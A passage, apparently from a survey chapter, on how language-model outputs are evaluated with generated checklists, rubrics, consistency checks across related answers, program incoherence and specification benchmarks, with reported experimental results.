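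Of the two direct methods most often mentioned for evaluating responses, only TICK works from the request alone. RocketEval, which is meant to let a very small model replace an expensive judge, also needs existing annotations. The small model answers the checklist questions, and the system scores the response using the model's confidence in each answer and item weights adjusted to agree with the annotations. With Gemma-2-2B as the checker, Wei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences, comparable to GPT-4o's, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. But each checklist item belongs to one request, so adjusting its weight presumably takes annotated responses to that request, which a benchmark has but a new request doesn't.

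### Adding up the answers

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every question is yes. In the terms used here, every property is valid and the set is sufficient. In practice, few systems require a yes to every question, and false alarms would accumulate if they did. Most methods use a weighted score instead. If item $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $a_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

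$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights this is simply the share of questions answered yes.

With a weighted score, a response can make up for failing one item by satisfying others. Gunjal and colleagues label each item essential, important or optional, and convert these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose a user asks, "Can I give my dog raisins?" Response A is "No. Raisins can poison dogs." Response B is "Sure, a few are fine! If she eats a whole packet, call your vet and watch for vomiting. Apple slices make a good treat too."

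| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that dogs should not eat raisins | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Says when to call a vet | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Names a symptom to watch for | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Suggests another treat | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Score | | 1.0/3.0 = 0.33 | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 |

Response B gets the only essential item wrong but scores twice as high as the correct answer, even though every item is reasonable and the checker made no mistakes.

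Gunjal and colleagues also use "pitfall" items, weighted 0.9, which a response satisfies by avoiding a common error. Adding the item "does not recommend raisins in any amount" would give A a score of 1.9/3.9, or 0.49, and B a score of 2.0/3.9, or 0.51. B, the wrong answer, still scores higher, even though the rubric now penalizes its mistake twice.

One remedy is to reject any response that fails an essential item. Yuan and colleagues do something similar in training. Their system generates fill-in-the-blank questions from a collection of facts, so the right answers are known. A response gets up to 0.75 points for its format, 6 points for the right answer, and up to 1 more point for reasoning that satisfies a checklist, but only if the answer is right. A response with a wrong answer therefore gets at most 0.75 points, however good its reasoning. Without a known answer, the rule would have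 to depend on a model's judgment of the essential item, and a single mistake would reject a good response or let a bad one through.

Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric, with its labels, and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. A sensible judge would rate response B low because it could poison the dog. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, and they describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. The user can still read the rubric but can no longer recompute the rating from it, so this method loses some of its advantage over a bare score of 7 out of 10.

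### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

Many of these rubrics are written to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Exact tests can supply the score in mathematics and programming, but not for most other requests. Viswanathan and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, uses checklists to score responses to those other requests.

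They generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item. When it was highly confident that code could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains the letter R at least three times, it also wrote a program to do so. They averaged the program's result, counted as 0 or 100, with the model's score.

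The researchers ranked the two responses in each pair by their weighted average score over all the checklist items. They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item, and trained the model to prefer the better response in each. They also added the same item to every checklist, requiring a direct response in a suitable tone, because models in early experiments had learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself.

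The table compares the trained models. The IFEval score is the loose score described earlier. The InFoBench score is the share of requirements satisfied, the FollowBench score is the share of responses that satisfy every constraint, and the Arena-Hard score is the share of comparisons won against an older GPT-4.

| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
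| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a model trained to score responses | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| Direct checklists | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 | not reported |
| Contrastive checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Viswanathan and colleagues report relative gains over the untrained model of 5.4% on FollowBench, 6.9% on InFoBench (the scores in the table imply 7.7%) and 6.4% on Arena-Hard. Contrastive checklists were the only signal that improved scores on all five benchmarks. On one of these, AlpacaEval, they raised the win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%, but Skywork raised it to 44.8%.

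The second row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter judge with almost the same prompt, but no checklist. Training on that judge's scores made the model slightly worse on all four benchmarks in the table. The checklist method scored 8 points higher than this baseline on InFoBench, though some of the gap may come from the fixed item and the code rather than the questions. InFoBench and FollowBench both measure whether a response meets a list of requirements, which is close to what the training rewarded, so the smaller gain on Arena-Hard is better evidence that the responses improved in general.

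Combining code with a model's judgment had mixed effects. On FollowBench, the score was 73.8 with the model alone, 73.6 with code alone and 75.3 with both. But when the researchers started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the score was 51.7 with code and 55.3 without it. One possible reason is that, unlike AutoIF in the previous section, they did not test the generated programs before using them. Averaging the two verdicts can also give partial credit to a response that has certainly failed. If a correct program finds only two R's and gives the item 0, but the model gives it 80, the average is 40.

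The checklists were not especially good at predicting which response people prefer. Checklist scores picked the preferred response 71.4% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and 80.7% of the time on difficult chat questions, compared with 89.9% for Skywork. But training with Skywork gave worse results on three of the four benchmarks in the table above, so accuracy on preference pairs seems a poor guide to how useful a checker is for training.

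Grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 processors. Asking for each score 5 times instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, except on FollowBench, where the gains became less consistent.

### Rubrics as Rewards, and rubrics by physicians

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both with access to reference answers. Qwen wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini rated them using that question's rubric. Their best version outperformed training on a single overall rating without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

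HealthBench differs from generated rubrics in that people write its properties. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric by physicians. The 262 physicians involved, who have practiced in 60 countries, wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI still used a model, GPT-4.1, to check responses against the criteria. Its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as often as physicians matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case, which the average scores hide.

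HealthBench includes physicians' rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues could train on some of its conversations with different kinds of rubric and test on 1,000 others. They also varied whether a reference answer was available.

| Training signal | Reference answer available | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | No | 23.9% |
| One overall rating | Yes | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric | No | 32.0% |
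| Generated rubric | Yes | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | | 34.8% |

The third row covers requests without a known answer. A rubric written from the question alone led to a score about 8 points higher than an overall rating did, and did as well as an overall rating based on a reference answer. Giving the rubric's author a reference answer added almost 4 points more and made generated rubrics as useful as the physicians' for this purpose, though not necessarily equal in quality.

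Small differences between these scores probably mean little. Two experiments that appear to use the same setup, with rubrics by o3-mini and reference answers, scored 35.9% and 37.2%. By that standard, the choice of generator made only a modest difference when no reference was available. GPT-4o's rubrics led to 34.2% and those of the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct to 31.9%. Removing the items' importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights don't seem to have helped. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%.

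A fixed list of general items, such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Zhou and Tan found the opposite for replies to reviews. The variety of the medical questions may explain the difference, since a list that has to fit all of them can't include items about specifics such as bicarbonate.

The HealthBench gains may partly come from the model learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, because GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings in training and also graded the main test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its answers are multiple choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

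### When checklists bring models closer to people

Training results show that checklists can be useful, but not whether they make individual verdicts more accurate. To test this, Furuhashi and colleagues had models judge responses with and without checklists, then compared the verdicts with human ones. They used 885 pairs of responses from the LLMBar dataset, in which people had marked the better response, and 250 responses to InFoBench instructions, which three experts had each rated from 1 to 5.

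GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways: with a plain prompt, with four variations of it, and with TICK's prompt without its examples. The variations asked for half as many items, one and a half times as many, more specific items, or a revision of the first list. GPT-4o and seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters then judged every case ten times, and could mark an item as not applicable.

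Checklists generally helped in the pairwise comparisons, where six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, the results depended on the kind of checklist. Every judge agreed most with people when it used some kind of checklist, but half of the judges agreed least when they used another kind, and the other half when they used the plain prompt. No way of writing checklists was best throughout, so picking one in advance doesn't guarantee an improvement.

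They also tried using checklists only where a judge seemed unsure, meaning that its ten verdicts without a checklist varied. In pairwise comparisons, this made a statistically significant difference for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. For scores from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference for any of the 48.

Small judges gained only slightly in the pairwise comparisons. But Wei and colleagues found that checklists let a small judge match GPT-4o, and Gunjal and colleagues found the largest gains for small judges. Both methods gave the generator a reference answer. If the checklist already contains the answer, a small judge only has to look for it in the response. If the checklist was written from the request alone, the judge may still have to do most of the difficult work. Gunjal and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Rubrics written without a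 reference answer helped judges of various sizes pick the preferred response more accurately, and rubrics written with one helped more.

One item for mathematical questions in Furuhashi and colleagues' paper is "Does the calculated value match the correct answer?" This item is valid and even sufficient, but the checker has to solve the problem to apply it. For the derivative of $2x^2 + 5x$, the prompt for more specific items produced an item checking whether the response simplifies to $4x + 5$. A weak checker can apply that item, but only because the generator solved the problem first. If the generator's answer to a harder problem were wrong, a checker using the same kind of item would reject every correct response.

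The researchers then removed items one at a time to see which ones affected a small judge's agreement with people. In checklists that lowered agreement, about 40% of the items moved the judge away from the human scores, though usually not by much. The researchers read a sample of these items and still judged over 85% of them usable. Many also matched items that people had written for the same instructions.

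The human scores may be part of the problem. The correlation between the experts who rated the InFoBench responses was only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. One generated item was whether a letter has about 250 words, and a person had independently written nearly the same item. If the experts didn't count the words before giving a letter 4 out of 5, a judge that applied this item correctly would agree with them less often.

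## Properties that compare several outputs

Every property so far applies to a single output. A tester can also ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. In the earlier example of the mill fire, any date in the 1780s looks plausible by itself. But if one answer gives March 1784 as the date of the fire and another gives 1786 as the year the miller died in it, at least one answer is wrong.

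### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a condition that links the correct outputs for two or more related inputs. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form, which with slightly different letters is

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow S(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the correct outputs for $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If $R$ holds for the inputs, $S$ must hold for the correct outputs, so a tester picks inputs that satisfy $R$ and checks $S$ on the model's outputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) uses a database query as an example. Loosening a query can't reduce the number of results, so if a search for red cars returns 40 and a search for all cars returns 35, the tester can tell that the database has a bug without knowing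 how many cars there are.

Some relations are the same for all inputs. For example, rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. A model may have to write the new wording each time, but the two answers should always match.

Other relations make sense only for one particular input. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Generating the group-stage question requires knowledge of how the tournament works, and the pair of questions can't be reused to check a forecast about interest rates.

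### NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues designed a language called NOMOS, in which users write such relations for learned models. A specification states how to build the related inputs, runs the model on each, and gives the condition that the outputs should meet. One of their properties for a model that approves or refuses credit is that asking for more money shouldn't improve an applicant's chances. In NOMOS it could look like this, with made-up amounts:

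```
input a1;                                  # an applicant
var amount := getFeat(a1, 4);
var a2 := setFeat(a1, 4, amount + 1000);   # same person, larger loan
requires amount <= 10000;
output d1;
output d2;
{
    d1 = predict(a1)
    d2 = predict(a2)
}
ensures d2 <= d1;                          # 0 = refused, 1 = approved
```

NOMOS turns this condition into a test program that draws applicants at random and records every violation. Christakis and colleagues call the condition a 2-safety property because checking it takes two runs of the model. Another of their properties takes 20 runs, comparing ten simulated moon landings from one starting state with ten from an easier one, because chance affects each landing.

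They wrote 32 properties for models that handled tables, images, speech, hotel reviews and simulated robots, ran 5,000 tests of each property, and found violations of 26. On the loan property above, a decision tree averaged 122 distinct violations and a neural network had none. Another property required that adding misdemeanours to a person's record not lower the model's estimate of the risk of reoffending. The neural network violated it in about 620 tests, and the decision tree never did.

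Not all of these violations prove an error. Christakis and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate model could violate one of their properties. For instance, if people who ask for larger loans repay them more often, a model that predicts repayment correctly will violate the loan property. The property then reflects what the user wants from the model, which may be a good reason to enforce it, but it isn't valid in the sense used here.

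### Chess engines

Relations that hold for all inputs are particularly useful when nobody can judge the output directly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. A beginner can't say whether its evaluation of a position is right, but can see that rotating the board shouldn't change the evaluation if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. (Pawns move in only one direction, so with pawns on the board a rotation does matter.)

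Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board shifted the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as much per position reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. These results are from 2023 and may not describe current engines, but they show that a program can be superhuman overall and still make mistakes a novice can recognize.

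### A forecast and its negation

Forecasting suits this kind of check because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. Suppose a user asks, "Will parliament pass the housing bill this year?" and the model answers 0.7. A generator writes the negation, "Will the year end without parliament passing the housing bill?", and the model answers 0.5 in a separate session. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2.

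At least one forecast is therefore wrong, but the numbers don't show which. If the true chance that the bill passes is 0.7, only the second forecast is wrong, and it should have been 0.3. If the true chance is 0.5, only the first is wrong, and if it is 0.6, both are off by 0.1. Whatever the true chance, at least one forecast is off by at least 0.1.

Splitting the difference and reporting 0.6 and 0.4 removes the contradiction, but it makes a correct forecast worse if 0.7 was right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of adjustment with a method that also uses the forecaster's reasoning. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers improved the score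 by 2.8%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and then revise them improved it by 9.3%, but only by 2.7% if it didn't see the reasoning. Knowing why the forecaster gave each forecast seems to help a lot in working out which one is wrong.

### Ten checks on forecasters

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should sum to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. When they told the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%. But large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so reducing one inconsistency didn't make the model more consistent in general.

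*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten checks. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and a second call to a model rejected sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical structure. The forecaster then answered each question separately. The paper counted a set of answers as a violation if they were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a question and its negation.

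The table shows four of the ten checks and how often o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, violated each on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns show how closely the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score across the forecasters tested. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Condition | o1-mini's violations | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
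|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | $p(A) = p(A \text{ reworded})$ | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $p(A) \le p(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | $p(A) \cdot p(B \text{ given } A) = p(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Scores on the conditional check correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Scores on the negation check correlated moderately with accuracy on one set and negatively on the other. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small selection of forecasters, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to pass particular checks. This made it more consistent on those checks but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency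 on other checks.

### Newer measurements

All of those models are old now, and more recent results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes logical consistency on mutually exclusive and nested events as already largely mature in most models. But when Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast each question separately, the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its negation averaged 0.047. A constant gap of about 0.22, slightly worse than in the housing-bill example, would give the same average, although a few very large gaps could account for much of it.

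Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's return for a given stock. They measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. In the housing-bill example, a bettor could sell the model a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if the bill passes, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way, a profit of 20 cents, or $0.10 per ticket. The worse of the two forecasts must also be wrong by at least 0.10, and Andrews and Sarkar prove that this minimum error equals the guaranteed profit per ticket for any set of events.

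The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency was close to the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so randomness wasn't the main cause of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user felt optimistic about the stock, increased the inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold.

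When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. Differences in how testers present the questions may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies. Separate sessions are better for finding errors because the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

The strongest recent models do well when they are given all the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models records from which to infer a hidden cause, then checked whether their answers satisfied the law of total probability. Under this law, for example, the chance of rain tomorrow must equal the chance of a storm times the chance of rain if there is one, plus the chance of no storm times the chance of rain without one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average discrepancies equivalent to about 2 and 3 percentage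 points for probabilities near 50%. The models almost always passed simpler checks. GPT-5.1 may have done worse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment partly because it searched the web separately for each question and could find different evidence each time.

Training a model to forecast can improve its results on some checks and worsen them on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reran Paleka and colleagues' checks on Qwen3-8B before and after such training. Violations fell by 15% overall on the betting measure and by 67% on the consequence check, but they increased on the negation check.

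### Incoherence between programs

A tester can also compare several outputs for the same input. If a model writes two programs for one task and they return different results for the same value, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measurement. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two programs that the model writes independently for a task, $z$ a randomly chosen value to pass to them, and $f$ the correct function. The incoherence $I$ and the error $E$ are

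$$I = P\big(y_1(z) \neq y_2(z)\big), \qquad E = P\big(y_1(z) \neq f(z)\big)$$

Measuring $E$ requires the correct function, but measuring $I$ only requires running the programs. Whenever the two programs disagree, at least one of them differs from $f$. Each does so with probability $E$, so the chance that at least one does is at most $2E$, and therefore

$$I \le 2E$$

If two programs disagree on 12% of values, the model's error on the task is at least 6%.

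Incoherence gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound. Suppose that for a certain value, seven out of ten programs return the right result and three return the same wrong one. The incoherence is the probability that two programs picked at random (possibly the same one twice) disagree, which is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The error must be at least half that, or 21%, and it is actually 30%. If three programs are right and seven share the wrong result, the incoherence is still 0.42, but the error is 70%. If all ten return the same wrong result, the incoherence is 0 and the error is 100%.

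Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which the researchers ran on 1,000 input values.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error, tasks without any disagreement | 19% | 5% |
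| Rank correlation between incoherence and actual errors | 0.92 | 0.94 |

For the last row, they ranked the models by the share of tasks on which the programs disagreed, and again by the share of tasks with actual errors. The two rankings were nearly the same. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, and models of more similar ability would be harder to rank.

Agreement was much less reassuring about individual tasks. On MBPP, even when all ten programs agreed on every value tested, the results were wrong 19% of the time on average. Writing more programs helped. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks detected was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Making the model's choices more random also helped, raising the share from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest, because a model that keeps writing the same program can't disagree with itself.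 (Comparing generated programs with generated tests relies on a similar idea, which a later section covers as a way to filter the tests.)

Valentin and colleagues report that the method produces no false positives, but this relies on their assumption that each task has only one correct function. Two programs for the earlier "remove duplicates" request could disagree and both be correct under different readings of it. The disagreement is still worth reporting to the user, who can say which result she wanted.

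### Consistent but wrong

A model that is wrong in a consistent way passes all these checks. If the housing bill has a 10% chance of passing, a forecaster that answers 0.9 for passing and 0.1 for not passing is wrong, but its answers sum to 1. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but consistent.

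A model can satisfy a property just because it ignores the feature the property is about. For example, a model that ignores someone's felonies will never rate them a lower risk for committing more. No model violated six of the properties that Christakis and colleagues wrote in NOMOS, but four of those six were about features that almost never affected the models' outputs.

Adding more checks makes it harder to pass by luck or with a trick such as always answering 50%. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would need a consistent picture of the world to pass a wide variety of checks. But a consistent picture can still be false, so a forecaster that relies on last year's polls could pass every check and be wrong about the election. Similarly, comparing programs by different models instead of one helps only if the models make different mistakes. A later section discusses why they often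 don't.

These checks are therefore most useful when they fail. If the relation is valid, any violation proves at least one error, no matter how good the model is or how long it takes to learn the right answer. Andrews and Sarkar found inconsistencies in forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead, which can't be scored for accuracy until the mid-2030s. A user who sees 0.7 and 0.5 for the housing bill can't tell which to believe, but she knows not to rely on either without looking further.

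### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

That proof depends on the generated question having the intended relation to the original. Suppose the original question is "Will the company lay off more than 1,000 people this year?" and the generator paraphrases it as "Will the company cut more than 1,000 jobs this year?" A company can also cut jobs by not replacing people who retire, so a forecaster that answers 0.3 to the first question and 0.5 to the second may be right both times. The paraphrase check requires equal answers, so it raises a false alarm. The rule that rewording shouldn't change the answer is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the questions have different meanings. The valid relation is that the first probability can't exceed the second, and these answers satisfy it.

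Such differences are easy to miss. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still warn that some might describe different events. In one of their examples, "by 2035" becomes "before 2035", and some readers would think only "by 2035" includes 2035 itself.

Negations can go wrong in the same way. A generator might negate "Will Ana win her chess game?" as "Will Ana lose her chess game?", even though the game could be a draw. Answers of 0.5 and 0.3 are then consistent, because they leave a 20% chance of a draw. But if the answers were 0.7 and 0.5, they would still prove an error, since she can't both win and lose and the probabilities add up to more than 1.

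Yuan and colleagues measured how often their generator, Claude Opus 4.7, made such mistakes. A judge model approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations and 1,562 of 1,587 chains of events in which each implies the next. It approved only 369 of 404 partitions, which are sets of events of which exactly one must happen. The researchers then read 50 approved examples of each kind and found no mistakes. This doesn't rule out a low rate of mistakes, because even if 5.8% of the approved negations were invalid, a sample of 50 would contain no invalid ones about 5% of the time.

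A rate like that matters more when the forecaster fails less often. o1-mini violated 58% of negation checks, so invalid questions at a rate of 5.8% could account for at most a tenth of its violations. If a better model violated only 3%, invalid questions could account for all of its violations.

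## Measuring the quality of a property generator

Yuan and colleagues read 50 of a generator's negations. A manual check like this can find invalid properties but not missing ones, and it requires a person who can judge each property. Most studies of generators use one or more of four other measurements.

| Measurement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of known correct outputs | Correct outputs for each request | Correct outputs that nobody collected, and all misses |
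| Rejection of known wrong outputs | Wrong outputs for each request | Mistakes that nobody collected, and all false alarms |
| Match with properties written by people | Human properties for each request | Valid properties that people didn't write, and errors in theirs |
| Accuracy of the final verdict | Outputs or pairs that somebody has labelled | Whether an error came from the generator, the checker or the rule that combines the results |

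Suppose that for the request "name a prime between 90 and 110", a generator writes the properties "is odd" and "has three digits". A tester has one known correct output, 101, and two known wrong ones, 99 and 102. The properties accept 101, reject 99 for having two digits and reject 102 for being even, so the generator scores perfectly on the first two measurements. The properties also correctly pick 103 over 100. Yet they reject 97, which is correct, and accept 105, which is wrong. Only the third measurement reveals the problem, because a person would probably have written "is prime" and "is between 90 and 110", and neither generated property matches either.

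All four measurements need requests that already have answers or good criteria. People want to use the generator on requests that have neither, and those may well be harder.

### Right and wrong cases in CodeSpecBench

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied the first two measurements to program specifications, using 2,494 problems from the programming-exercise website LeetCode. For each problem, a model reads the description and writes two Python functions. The precondition checks whether an input is allowed, and the postcondition checks whether a result is right for that input.

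To collect test cases, the researchers had three models propose inputs, some deliberately invalid, and submitted them to the website's online judge. Inputs that the judge refused became wrong cases for the precondition, and those it accepted became correct cases, along with the outputs it returned. To collect wrong results, the researchers had three models of different strengths try to solve each problem and kept the outputs that differed from the judge's. Each problem had an average of 68 wrong results and up to 50 cases of each other kind. Because the wrong results come from real attempts, they are harder to reject than absurd ones would be.

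A second set of tasks uses 500 reported issues in large Python projects. Correct behaviour is what the repaired project does on the developers' tests, and wrong behaviour is what the unrepaired project does on the tests that expose the bug.

The scoring is strict. A specification gets credit for accepting correct cases only if it accepts all of them, and for rejecting wrong cases only if it rejects all of them. These are the scores of four of the stronger models, all from 2025:

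| Model | Exercises: accepts all correct | Exercises: rejects all wrong | Exercises: both | Projects: accepts all correct | Projects: rejects all wrong | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |

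The specifications were mostly too loose on the exercises and too strict on the large projects. Many of the failures on the projects occurred because the specification's code referred to parts of the project that couldn't be located. A specification that crashes this way rejects both correct and incorrect behaviour, so some of the rejections in the sixth column are probably crashes that had nothing to do with the bug.

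Chen et al. conclude that writing a specification is much harder than writing the program. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for instance, solves 77.2% of the project issues, according to its developer. He et al. seemed to find the opposite, since their model wrote useful properties more often than correct programs. But they needed only one property per problem, whereas CodeSpecBench requires something close to a sufficient set. It also requires the specification to recognize invalid inputs, which a program for these exercises doesn't have to do. For the two models whose errors the researchers classified, mistakes about the type or range of values accounted for about half of the failed cases.

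A specification can also fail this test and still be useful. Fewer than a fifth of the specifications that Qwen3-32B wrote without its reasoning mode passed. But using its specifications to rank ten programs it had written for each problem produced a correct top choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a random pick.

A benchmark that stores one correct output per input can misjudge postconditions when several outputs are correct. One exercise asks for the positions of two numbers in a list that add up to a target. For the list [3, 2, 4] and the target 6, the stored answer is [1, 2], counting from zero. The description doesn't say which position comes first, so [2, 1] is also correct, and a postcondition that requires the smaller position first is invalid. A benchmark that has only [1, 2] can't detect this. It might even count [2, 1] as wrong and penalize a postcondition for accepting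 it.

### Valid alternatives in SpecGuardBench

One remedy is to test the properties on several different correct outputs. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced an efficient way to get them. Claude Opus 5 split the descriptions of 30 features from open-source Python projects into separate requirements, then wrote a program for each requirement that violates only that one. Each program still satisfies the feature's other requirements, so it can serve as a valid alternative implementation when testing the properties for those requirements.

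Suppose a function that lists primes must return them in descending order and must report an error when a is greater than b. A program that returns an empty list instead of the error violates the second requirement, but a check for the first should accept it.

In each of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, a coding agent reads one requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation, then writes executable checks and scenarios in which to run them. Zhong and colleagues kept a violating program only if it passed the project's existing tests and GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed that it broke only the intended requirement. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the resulting 291 tasks and confirmed 98% of these decisions.

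| Agent's model | Rejects the violating program | Rejects a correct program | Judges every program correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Current models have this weakness too. However, the violating programs are unusually hard to catch because each had already passed a test suite. A check would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

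Including the alternatives greatly increased the measured rate of false alarms. On a subset of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3's checks never rejected the reference implementation, so a benchmark with only that program would have reported no false alarms for this model. With the alternatives included, its checks rejected a correct program in 12% of tasks. The rate rose from 4% to 21% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 4% to 19% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are lower bounds, because a few alternatives can't expose every unnecessary requirement in the checks.

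The researchers then repeated these 100 tasks but showed the agents the violating program as the reference. The agents were told to follow the written requirement, but weren't told in either experiment whether the reference met it. The share of tasks in which they judged every program correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's checks caught the violation in 33% of tasks, down from 66%, and rejected the correct program, which the agent hadn't seen, in 31%, up from 4%.

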